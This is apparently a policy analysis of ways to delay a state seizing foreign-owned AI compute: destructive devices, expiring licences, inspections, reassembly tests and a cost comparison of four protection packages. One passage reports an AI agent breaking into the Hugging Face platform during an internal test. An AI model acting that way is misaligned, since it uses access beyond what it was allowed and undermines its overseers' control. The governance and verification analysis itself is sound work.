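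**Spurious signals** can come from a voltage dip, a faulty sensor or a bad software update. If each of the example site's 9,900 compute trays had its own destructive device, and each device fired by mistake once in 100,000 years on average, at least one would fire by mistake in about 10 per cent of years. Losing a single tray is a minor expense if the damage does not spread, but one fault in a central controller could destroy them all, so designers should worry much more about the controller.

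**Maintenance** can cause either kind of mistake. A technician may set off a device while replacing a part, or isolate it and forget to reconnect it. At the failure rate of a mature cluster, technicians would open about ten trays a day. If they forgot to reconnect one device in 50, about 73 trays would be unprotected after a year without checks. That is less than 1 per cent of the site, but well above the 13 trays that could complete a small prohibited run.

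**Insiders** might trigger the measures out of anger, for money or under threat. If 200 people could each do so alone, and one person in 1,000 would misuse that access in a given year, the annual chance of sabotage would be 18 per cent. Requiring two people from separate organisations would cut this risk sharply, as South Africa's divided vaults did for its nuclear weapons. An insider can also quietly disconnect the trigger, so the person who maintains it should not be the only one who checks it.

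An outside attacker could turn the measures against their owner, as the bomb at Mülheim did by chance. A criminal gang would struggle to damage thousands of trays one at a time, but if it gained control of the trigger, it could threaten to destroy them all. A third country might forge a trigger command to make two rivals blame each other. Keeping the destructive controls off public networks would make both attacks harder, but it would also make the controls harder for a legitimate authority abroad to use.

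### Estimating the chance of a false trigger

A rough estimate needs only the number of alarms and the failure rate of each check:

*annual chance of a false trigger ≈ false alarms per year × chance that one passes every check*

If the checks are independent, the chance that a false alarm passes all of them is the product of its chances of passing each one. Suppose a site has 50 false alarms a year. The duty officer wrongly passes 10 per cent of them, a separate monitoring team passes 5 per cent of those that reach it, and the states holding the keys approve 2 per cent of those the team passes. One false alarm in 10,000 then leads to action, so the site has a 0.5 per cent chance of a false trigger each year. With 20 such sites, the chance of at least one false trigger is about 10 per cent a year.

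The weakest assumption here is that the three groups make errors independently, because all three may be looking at data from the same sensors. If one false alarm in 1,000 comes from a fault or forgery that deceives all three, the annual chance of accidental triggering at a single site rises from 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Adding a fourth check that uses the same data would barely reduce false triggers and would cause more real seizures to be missed. If each check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of real alarms, three checks miss about 14 per cent of seizures and four miss about 19 per cent. Giving one of the existing groups its own source of information, such as a satellite image or a telephone call to an off-site inspector, would help more.

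Because seizures are rare, false triggers can outnumber real ones. If a seizure has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and the checks let 86 per cent of real alarms through, a site with a 5 per cent annual chance of a false trigger would have about six false triggers for every real one. For nine in ten triggers to be real, each site would have to average less than one false trigger in 1,000 years. That target seems reasonable for destruction but needlessly strict for suspending licences.

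### Objections to mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's threat of mutual destruction would let a rival trigger the measures. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique of the AI Futures Project plan, objects that the plan describes this threat in detail but gives the two governments no procedure for settling disputes before they carry it out. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other over whether to ban a new training method.

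One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the best choice. He invited the critic to propose a better system of international governance. He also argued that openness about research combined with mutual destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose.

The critic responded to the reply with two further objections. The first is that a dangerous advance in AI gives no clear signal. Nuclear deterrence relies partly on radar that can detect missiles, and each side knows that the other has it. But a government judging an AI violation would have to rely on experts who often disagree. The critic expects leaders to conclude that the threat is more likely to serve some other purpose than to deal with a real AI emergency.

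The second objection concerns that other purpose. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might destroy both countries' computing power to gain an advantage. An unstable leader might also do it for no good reason. Governments might therefore refuse to sign, since they would be accepting a definite new danger to reduce a vague one.

The objection about signals is weaker for an open seizure, which several states can see at once, than for a secret training run or a gradual takeover. Limiting the trigger to a published list of physical events would therefore answer part of the objection, but the trigger would not work against violations that leave no such evidence.

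The risk of misuse is harder to remove, since a government that can destroy a site during a seizure can also destroy it during a trade dispute. Requiring joint consent would help, because a third state would have little reason to join an unrelated quarrel, but it would also weaken the threat Plan A relies on, that either power can act alone. Reversible measures reduce the harm from misuse, but a rival could still use repeated shutdowns to extract concessions.

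### Whether prepared destruction deters or provokes

Whether denial measures deter a host depends partly on how likely it thinks they are to work. Suppose a host values an intact cluster at 100 units and expects a seizure to cost it 40 in sanctions and lost trade. Without denial measures, it would gain 60. If it thinks the measures have a 70 per cent chance of destroying the cluster, seizing it would bring an average loss of 10. But if a surprise raid or cyberattack would cut that chance to 40 per cent, the host would expect to gain 20.

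In this example, preparing to destroy the cluster makes surprise more valuable to the host, although it never makes seizure more attractive than it would be if the cluster were unprotected. A host that might have sent lawyers and officials could send special forces instead, so staff would face more danger even if seizures became rarer.

Prepared destruction could provoke a seizure if the host depends on the cluster. A government whose hospitals, banks and industry run on its domestic data centres could seize them to stop a rival from destroying them, even if it did not want to break the agreement. The fear of misuse that the critic of Plan A describes would give it that motive, and a political crisis could make it urgent. Prepared destruction is therefore most promising for foreign-owned hardware that the host does not rely on. For a state's own sites, expiring licences under joint control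 are less provocative, because the hardware would survive a mistaken or hostile shutdown and could be restored to service.

### Legal authority to disable or destroy

Custodians also need to know that they are allowed to act. The MIRI draft forbids destroying chips without oversight, to prevent parties from falsely reporting chips as destroyed. As written, that rule could make emergency destruction a violation, since inspectors might be under arrest or out of the country. The parties would have to authorise emergency destruction in advance. A standing authorisation could name the site, the people who may act and the events that permit it, and require everyone to preserve the remains until inspectors can count them.

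National law is no clearer. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that under recent American proposals it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

The most direct proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Homeland Security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*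 (2026) says this power is for "certain emergency situations".

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

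According to Broadband Breakfast, a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, instead covers transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports, and its original text would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. Incident reports might help the government notice a problem, but they would not give anyone the power to trigger the measures.

Even the Kill Switch Act would do little about a seized cluster. It applies to AI systems, so a company could obey an order by stopping a model while leaving every accelerator working. Its 15-day reporting deadline is longer than the ten-day emergency response estimated earlier. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the platform Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal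 test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

The bill would fill part of the gap that Colgan and colleagues found in American officials' legal powers. But the American government would hold the new power, even if it were the host state seizing the clusters. A shutdown order could help such a takeover by giving officials a lawful reason to enter a site and direct its staff. Other states' authority to disable those clusters would have to come from the treaty, and Congress would have to agree in advance that they could use it.

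## Inspecting and testing the measures

Every estimate of delay assumes that the site matches its owner's declaration. A few thousand hidden memory modules, or a crated rack that someone has secretly cabled, would make the estimate wrong. Inspectors can check the site in a fixed order: they count the hardware, match serial numbers, seal the stored parts, confirm how far each rack is assembled, and test the equipment that would disable or destroy the hardware. The IAEA has done similar work at nuclear sites for decades. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for denial measures at AI sites, so the steps below adapt nuclear and export-control practice, and figures without a named source are estimates.

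### Counting the hardware

The MIRI draft's register covers only AI chips, with their serial numbers where available. For denial measures, the register would have to cover every part that the owner stores apart or leaves uninstalled, such as switch trays, transceivers and memory modules, including spares. Scher and colleagues would let the inspectorate demand chain-of-custody records when chips move, and the same rule could apply to these parts.

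Inspectors then compare the records with a physical count. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) gives the calculation, which in plain words is:

*missing = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock*

No item that people can count one by one should be missing without explanation. Suppose the example 100-megawatt site had 100,000 transceivers at the last count, and has since received 1,500 and sent 600 for certified destruction. It should have 100,900. If inspectors find 100,880, they need an explanation for the missing 20, even though so few transceivers would barely help a host. Twenty missing compute trays would be an emergency, because 13 could exceed the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days.

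Checking all 9,900 compute trays by hand would take a long time, so inspectors would normally examine a random sample. The IAEA estimates its size as:

*sample = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)*

N is the number of items, D is the number that are missing or fake, and β is the chance of overlooking the fraud that inspectors will accept. For the example site, this gives:

| What the diverted trays could do in 90 days | Trays missing or fake | Sample for a 50% chance of detection | Sample for a 90% chance |
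|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 13 | 515 | 1,607 |
| A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 1,300 | 6 | 18 |

If each tray takes ten minutes to check, ten inspectors could check 18 trays in about 20 minutes, but 1,607 trays would take them three long days. Sampling is therefore a quick way to detect a large diversion. To rule out a small one, inspectors need some way of watching every tray.

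### Serial numbers and fakes

A matching serial number proves little if someone has moved the label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

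Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors receive a rack map and the names of the company's representatives in advance, then check those people's credentials on arrival, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. Attestation, in which a chip proves its identity using a built-in secret key, provides stronger proof. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that the keys in existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states.

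Attestation and checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers also require the chip to be switched on. Neither works on trays stored in crates or a warehouse, so inspectors would have to choose some crates at random and run the trays in a small test rack.

As another check, Avellar and Grunewald suggest demanding particular chips by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy. This would work even better for transceivers and memory modules, since a technician can remove them without dismantling a server.

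### Seals and cameras

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, but does not keep anyone out. The IAEA uses both passive and active seals. Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors recognise each one by its number and unique markings. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, such as an optical fibre, and records every opening. With both types, inspectors have to examine the seal, the way it is attached and the container, because a thief may cut through the back of the container without touching the seal.

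According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the agency uses each metal seal once and analyses it after removal to make sure it is the original. Inspectors photograph the pattern in a fibre-optic seal and compare the photograph with a new one on the next visit. A newer IAEA seal has patterns etched into its parts, which inspectors can also check on the spot.

Cameras record what happens between inspectors' visits. Cameras and seals together provide what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which lets inspectors rely on an earlier count without repeating it. Someone may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so inspectors recount what is inside before concluding that anything was stolen. Where recounting is difficult, the agency normally uses two surveillance or sealing measures together. For remote video inspections of data centres, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera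 to be in view of another, and warn that AI-generated video could replace a live feed.

### Parts that are small, numerous and easy to buy

The IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras worldwide in 2023. A single site with 550 Vera Rubin racks might have 100,000 transceivers and 158,000 memory modules, so sealing each part is not feasible. Inspectors could instead seal boxes of 200 parts, which would take about 1,300 seals, and open a few boxes at random.

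Undeclared parts are a harder problem, because even a perfect count of the declared ones cannot show whether identical parts exist elsewhere. Nuclear material is difficult to buy and gives off radiation. Scher and Thiergart point out that lost AI chips have no such distinctive physical property and look much like other computers from a distance. Transceivers are even harder to track, because ordinary data centres buy them routinely.

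Inspectors would therefore have to look beyond the site. Manufacturers could report the serial numbers of parts they sell into the host state, and inspectors could compare those sales with what ordinary data centres there use. The IAEA learned a similar lesson in Iraq. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, and it later began to assess each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Some purchases will still go through front companies, so a designer should assume that the host has a hidden stock of any part that is cheap and widely sold.

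### Checking assembly and disabling equipment

Inspectors can confirm that a rack is only partly assembled by checking that its connectors are capped, its cooling loop is dry and its power supply is disconnected. Worn connectors, traces of coolant or unexpectedly new firmware would suggest that somebody has practised assembling it.

How often inspectors need to return depends on how fast the host could restart a cluster. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of roughly a bomb's worth within one month. The MIRI draft requires a new register every 90 days, which is too slow because a host could restart a crated cluster in about 60 days. Active seals on the crates and on the hall's circuit breakers, reporting daily to inspectors abroad, would close most of that gap.

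Inspectors also have to check that each disabling device is in place, connected and reporting its condition. Technicians at the example site might leave 73 trays unprotected over a year by forgetting to reconnect devices. If inspectors checked every recently opened tray once a month, no more than about six trays would be unprotected at any time, fewer than the 13 that could complete a small prohibited run.

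Expiring licences are the easiest measure to test because the test does no damage. Inspectors can let the licences lapse on a few randomly chosen racks, confirm that the chips stop, and then renew the licences. This shows that the mechanism works when nobody is attacking it. To learn how well it would withstand an attack by a host, the parties would have to give a skilled team a few hundred chips and several months to try to defeat it.

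### A timed reassembly exercise

The most direct way to measure the delay from partial assembly is to time a skilled team putting some racks back into service. Inspectors should choose the racks at random, and the team should be free to improvise as a host would.

Suppose that 20 people restore ten crated racks, working ten hours a day, and finish in seven days. The example site has 55 times as many racks. If the host has 100 workers, five times as many as the team, simple scaling multiplies seven days by 11 and gives 77. That is almost the 78-day restart that a 90-day response requires. Timing each stage separately gives a very different answer:

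| Stage | Exercise: 10 racks, 20 workers | Full site, 100 workers | Full site, 300 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing racks | 1 day | 11 days | 3.7 days |
| Cabling | 1 day | 11 days | 3.7 days |
| Coolant and firmware | 1 day | 11 days | 3.7 days |
| Burn-in | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Repairs and network tuning | 1 day | 14 days (assumed) | 14 days (assumed) |
| **Total** | **7 days** | **50 days** | **28 days** |

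Burn-in takes three days regardless of the number of racks, because they can all run at once. The first three stages depend on labour, so the host can shorten them by hiring more workers. The 28-day figure assumes that software and engineers are ready at the start. If they arrive only on day 21, burn-in has to wait and the total rises to 38 days.

Even the stage-by-stage estimate may be too long. Crews get faster with practice. If the average labour per rack fell by a tenth each time the number of finished racks doubled, the 33 days of labour in the 100-worker case would shrink to 18. A host could also work at night, shorten burn-in, abandon faulty racks and begin testing the first racks while crews install the rest.

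It may also be too short. Testing ten racks reveals almost nothing about how long it takes to tune a network of 550, so the table has to assume 14 days. A small sample can also miss rare faults. If one rack in 50 has a serious defect, the full site has 11 defective racks, but a sample of ten will include none of them 82 per cent of the time. The team can take replacements from a storeroom that a full restart would soon empty, and it may be more skilled than anyone the host can hire.

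Running the exercise at two sizes, such as ten racks and then 60, would show which stages take longer as the number of racks increases. The team should also record when the first rack could run a trained model, because that time matters most if the host already has the weights of a capable one. Since practice makes a crew quicker, the owner should use engineers from outside the host state and preferably hold the exercise outside it too.

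### Testing destruction without using it

A full test of a destructive measure would destroy the cluster, so engineers have to test its parts separately. They can check the sensors, backup batteries and controllers individually. They can also send a simulated command along the real route, with a recorder in place of the destructive part, to check whether the signal arrives and how long it takes. They have to isolate the real device first so that the test doesn't trigger it, and a different person should confirm afterwards that it has been reconnected.

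Engineers can test whether the device ruins chips by using it on a random sample of trays. If it destroys all of 59 trays, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one tray in 20. To show with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 100, it would have to destroy all of 299. At about $300,000 of chips per tray, the first test costs about $18 million and the second about $90 million.

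The MIRI draft already requires certified destruction of broken and surplus chips, so hardware awaiting destruction would be a cheaper source of test trays. Trays with working accelerators but some other fault would be suitable, though they may be older than the trays in service and behave differently.

The owner should then have a good repair workshop try to revive the accelerators in the wrecked trays, since a host would do the same.

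These tests leave several things unknown. Devices that work individually may interfere with one another when thousands act at once. Parts age, and a host may have tampered with some of them. Engineers have to break the final connection for safety, so a simulated command never tests it. At Remagen, the firing circuit passed its last test eight minutes before the main charges failed to fire.

### Signs that a host is preparing

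Noticing preparations early gives other states more time to respond, but most of the signs have ordinary explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts missing from the register | bulk buying in a shortage, poor records | whether they match the parts stored abroad |
| Local staff training for jobs that foreigners already do | the host's employment rules | whether they are learning to restart an idle cluster |
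| New power lines or generators | expansion, an unreliable grid | whether the power goes to an undeclared building |
| Delays to inspectors | security alerts, visa problems | what moved on site while they waited |

Suppose a host has a 1 per cent chance of planning a seizure in a given year, and each of the first three signs appears in 60 per cent of years with such a plan and 10 per cent of years without one. One sign raises the probability to about 6 per cent, and all three together raise it to 69 per cent. The 69 per cent figure assumes that the signs are independent, but an ordinary expansion would produce all three at once. Inspectors should give more weight to signs that an expansion does not explain, such as a stock of exactly the memory module that the owner keeps abroad.

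Some preparations leave no visible signs at the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work as separate ways of finding hidden activity. The first two need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. For example, a government could train a small, trusted restart crew at a military base and keep it away from inspectors.

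Delay is especially hard to interpret, as in Iran's case. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites began that day. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot continue while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), while the United States, Britain, France and Germany have accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

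Iran may both fear another attack and have something to hide. A host whose data centres a rival has promised to destroy could also cite fear of attack to keep inspectors out. Seventeen months is ample time to restart a crated cluster, so waiting to establish the motive would be a mistake. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. The response could then be automatic but reversible, such as suspending licences until inspectors get in.

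### What to keep secret

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure. An owner can reduce this problem by removing storage drives before inspectors examine a tray. Denial measures add a further difficulty, because the evidence that reassures other states can also show the host how to get round the measures. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China jointly oversee the inspectorate, so a report on weaknesses at an American site would probably reach the host, the American government.

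How much this knowledge helps the host depends on the measure. Knowing that the compute trays are in another country does not help the host get them. But if it learns which memory module is missing, it knows what to stockpile, and if it learns how a destructive device detects intruders, it may be able to disarm the device. Local staff will discover a good deal anyway, so designers should prefer measures that would still work if the host knew everything except a key held abroad.

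Other measures need partial secrecy. The host has to know that a measure exists and roughly how much delay it causes, or it will not be deterred. It also needs enough information to keep its workers safe. It does not need the wiring plan or the notes from a reassembly exercise, which would show it how to restart the cluster. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. Here, that could mean that every party may examine the inspectors' test equipment, but nobody at the site knows which racks the inspectors will choose.

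The hardest case is a sealed device that the host is not allowed to open. The host may suspect that it hides a back door or poses a fire hazard, and other states may suspect that someone has tampered with it. Inspectors could dismantle 30 randomly chosen devices in a third country. If a tenth of all the devices had a visible defect, the inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one defective device. A flaw in the common design is harder to catch because it looks the same in every device. Outside experts might notice the flaw, but the more of them who study the design, the more likely the design is to leak to the host.

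## Weighing delay against cost and risk in a worked design

A denial measure that inspectors can verify may still not be worth the money. The measures cost money every year, some can wreck the hardware by accident, and the seizure they guard against may never happen. This section prices four packages of measures for a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the inputs are estimates, so the ranking of the packages is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

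### What the measures cost to run

Idle hardware is by far the largest cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so switching machines off saves little. If a site has $5 billion of hardware that lasts five years, the hardware loses $1 billion of value a year, and keeping half of it idle costs $500 million a year. Switching that half off would save only about $24 million a year in electricity, at the price and usage in Epoch AI's cost model.

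The five-year hardware life is a compromise. Fortune (2026) reports that the big cloud companies write off their hardware over five or six years, but that one analyst, Brightman, thinks the hardware loses its economic value in about three. SiliconANGLE expects the industry to settle on five. With a three-year life, keeping half the site idle would cost $833 million a year.

Rental prices provide another way to estimate the cost of idle GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the price in completed rentals was $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the whole site would earn about $6.6 million a day, or $2.4 billion a year, so leaving half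 of it idle would forgo $1.2 billion a year.

Newer chips earn more. The B200, the type of accelerator in a GB200 rack, had an implied rent of $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price the site's 40,000 accelerators would earn $9.1 million a day. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracked advertised rents from October 2024 to November 2026. The median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changed over that time, but a reserve that stays in crates for its first few years probably misses the years when it could earn the most.

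Adding lost rent to depreciation would count the same cost twice, because the rent pays for the hardware. The comparison below uses depreciation for hardware that stays idle for years and rent for short stoppages. During a shortage like that of 2026, this understates the cost of a reserve. An estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggests that it overstates the cost. They estimate that delaying a whole 100-megawatt site by a year costs more than $500 million, which would put half a site at about $250 million. But a company whose project is late may be able to put off buying the chips, whereas chips held in reserve depreciate from the day they arrive.

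Guards and inspectors are cheap by comparison. American Action Forum, a policy group, counts roughly 140 guards at each American nuclear plant. It puts pay at about $50,000 a year for most guards, but that figure is old. At $100,000 each including overheads, 140 guards would cost $14 million a year, and 20 resident inspectors and custodians at $300,000 each would add $6 million.

That is a lot by nuclear standards. In 2024 IAEA inspectors carried out just over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about two or three each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Keeping half of one AI site idle would cost roughly as much as the IAEA's entire operational regular budget for 2025, which was €435.8 million and also pays for work on food, health and climate.

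Insurance is harder to price. ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* cites estimates of $2 trillion in insurable data-centre assets and $10 billion in premiums for 2026, which implies an annual premium of about 0.5 per cent of asset value. At that rate, insuring $5 billion of hardware would cost $25 million a year, although insurers typically cover only a third to a half of a very large campus.

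Ordinary policies also exclude war, as Amazon learned after Iranian drones hit its Gulf data centres in March 2026. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* reports that the company gave customers about $150 million in credits. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, reports that the annual price of $100 million of war and terrorism cover there rose from $250,000 to $5 million. The most cover a broker could arrange for one data centre fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. Cover is easier to get elsewhere, and Oladimeji (2026) reports that the broker Aon now offers up to $1 billion of terrorism cover. No insurer appears to have published a price for a building with destructive devices in every tray. The comparison assumes that the ordinary premium doubles, but an insurer might refuse to cover the building.

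### The site and the four packages

The site is the foreign-owned one used throughout, with 550 GB200 racks, 9,900 compute trays and 40,000 accelerators. It mostly serves finished models and trains new ones four times a year. The other assumptions are:

- **Hardware:** it costs $5 billion and lasts five years. This is deliberately high. The price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s implies about $3.1 billion, and Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of server power implies $2.4 billion. But server prices rose sharply in early 2026, and the site also needs spares.
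- **Rent:** an H100-equivalent earns $2.74 an hour.
- **Restart:** the host needs 21 days for software and staff and 14 for integration and testing. It can get a few racks working by day 20.
- **Prohibited work:** a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which takes 1.16 million H100-equivalent-days.
- **Response:** other states stop the host on some day between day 30 and day 150, each equally likely. The average is 90 days.
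- **Harm:** a completed run does $100 billion of expected damage, equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.
- **Chance of seizure:** 1 per cent a year, where the calculation needs a figure.

The packages are as follows, and each of the last three includes the guards and inspectors.

**Guards only.** There are 140 guards and 20 inspectors and custodians. They can raise the alarm but cannot hold off an army.

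The owner keeps the switches and transceivers that connect the racks in a third country and brings them in for each training run. The parts are worth $200 million and weigh 30 tonnes. The host needs 42 days to replace them with older equipment, which is at the slow end of the earlier range. With that equipment, the site can train at 81 per cent of its normal speed.

If the owner runs 275 racks and leaves the other 275 in crates, the host can have the crated racks working by day 40, because the running racks supply tested software and spares.

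**Disable and destroy.** The whole site runs normally. Its chips need a licence that lasts for one day of use, held in firmware that the host can break in 60 days. Every compute tray has a device that ruins its accelerators, and two of three foreign states can order destruction. The order comes in time and works in 80 per cent of seizures. In those cases, the host can still use 6 per cent of the accelerators (1 per cent that the devices failed to ruin and 5 per cent that it repairs).

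The annual costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Cost | Guards only | Parts stored apart | Half unassembled | Disable and destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, inspectors and custodians at the site | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Idle hardware | – | 30 | 500 | – |
| Lost output | – | 53 | – | 17 |
| Storage, transport and handling damage | – | 12 | – | – |
| Devices, tests and licensing staff | – | – | – | 15 |
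| Extra insurance | – | – | – | 25 |
| Electricity saved | – | – | −24 | – |
| **Total** | **20** | **115** | **496** | **77** |

The $200 million of network equipment stored apart loses $40 million in value a year and is idle three-quarters of the time, so the idle time costs $30 million a year. Testing causes the lost output. If engineers need the whole site for two days each time they refit the network, four runs a year take eight days, at $6.6 million a day. Freight is a minor expense, at about $2 million for eight trips at $10 a kilogram. Handling damage to 2 per cent of the parts costs $4 million, and the warehouse and its custodians cost $6 million.

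Disable and destroy reduces output because repairs take longer. The owner can't keep spare compute trays in the storeroom, because the host would use them to replace the wrecked ones. About ten trays fail each day. If a replacement from abroad takes a week longer to arrive, 70 more trays are out of service at any time, and the site loses 0.7 per cent of its $2.4 billion annual output. The $15 million consists of $4 million for devices costing $2,000 each, $6 million for wrecking 59 trays in a test every five years, and $5 million for staff.

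### Restart times and accident losses

In the table, 1 per cent of capacity is about six racks and 10 per cent is 55.

| Package | 1% of capacity | 10% of capacity | Full capacity | Annual cost | Expected annual loss from false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards only | day 20 | day 27 | day 35 | $20 million | none |
| Parts stored apart | day 20 | day 40 | day 56 | $115 million | none |
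| Half unassembled | day 20 | day 27 | day 40 | $496 million | none |
| Disable and destroy | day 60 | over a year | over a year | $77 million | $8 million |

The last row describes a seizure in which destruction works. If destruction fails, only the licences delay the host, which reaches 1 per cent of capacity on day 60, 10 per cent on day 67 and full capacity on day 74.

The accident loss assumes that a false trigger destroys the hardware once in 1,000 years. That is the target suggested earlier for destructive measures, and a careless design could easily miss it. Losing $5 billion of hardware at that rate costs an average of $5 million a year. Replacing the hardware might take nine months, and the $1.8 billion of output lost in that time would add $1.8 million a year. A false suspension of the licences that stops the site for a day once every five years adds $1.3 million a year.

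That total excludes injuries and political damage. A single mistaken destruction might have a one-in-ten chance of wrecking the agreement. If its collapse did $100 billion of harm, this risk would add $10 million a year to the expected cost, more than the hardware and lost output together.

### When each package breaks even

An owner or a group of states should adopt a measure when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost plus its expected accident loss:

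*chance of seizure × harm × extra chance of stopping it > extra cost + extra accident loss*

The break-even probability is the right-hand side divided by the product of the harm and the extra chance. The measure is worth having if the annual chance of seizure is above this value.

The extra chance that other states act in time depends on when the host finishes its run. With guards only, the host does 87,000 H100-equivalent-days of work before the full cluster starts on day 35, then needs 10.7 more days and finishes on day 46. Other states act before then in (46 − 30) / 120, or 13 per cent, of cases. With the parts stored apart, the host finishes on day 68, and the chance rises by 19 points to 32 per cent. Storing the parts apart costs an extra $95 million a year, so it breaks even at 95 million / (100 billion × 0.19), or 0.5 per cent.

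| Package | Host finishes the run | Chance that others act first | Break-even chance of seizure each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards only | day 46 | 13% | 0.15% (1 in 650) |
| Parts stored apart | day 68 | 32% | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| Half unassembled | day 48 | 15% | 23% (about 1 in 4) |
| Disable and destroy | day 261, or day 84 if destruction fails | 89% | 0.09% (1 in 1,200) |

The guards-only figure compares the site with an unmonitored one, where other states would presumably notice a seizure too late. The other figures measure what each package adds to the guards.

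Leaving half the cluster unassembled is a poor bargain because it costs almost half a billion dollars a year and delays the host's run by only two or three days. Better crating would not make it worthwhile, since the host would finish on the working half by day 57 even if the crated half never started. An owner could get that same delay and save the money by buying only half the hardware.

All these probabilities depend on the assumed harm. If a completed run did $1 trillion of expected damage, they would be a tenth as large. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and anyone who agrees would put the harm far higher. Almost any measure that works would then pass the test, and the choice would depend on which one stops the most runs. Someone who expects a seizure to produce only a mediocre chatbot would conclude that almost no measure passes.

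Licences alone provide about two-fifths of the extra protection that disable and destroy offers over guards, for about a tenth of the extra cost. They would cost about $6 million a year more than guards, including the cost of false suspensions, and raise the chance of stopping the run from 13 to 45 per cent. Adding destruction costs another $59 million a year and raises that chance to 89 per cent, so destruction is worth adding if the chance of seizure is above 0.13 per cent. But if false triggers destroyed the site once in 20 years, the rate estimated earlier for checks that share faulty data, that threshold would rise to 0.9 per cent, and destruction would barely be worth adding at the assumed seizure chance of 1 per cent.

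Prepared destruction might also provoke a seizure. With these numbers, the annual chance of seizure would have to rise from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent before the package did worse than guards alone. This margin is wide, except perhaps where the host depends on the site.

### How the ranking changes

The next table gives each package's net benefit compared with an unmonitored site, in millions of dollars a year, rounded to the nearest ten. Net benefit is the harm prevented minus the cost and accident loss, assuming a 1 per cent annual chance of seizure. Where the average response time changes, the earliest and latest dates change in proportion.

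| Change from the base case | Guards only | Parts stored apart | Half unassembled | Disable and destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 200 | −340 | 800 |
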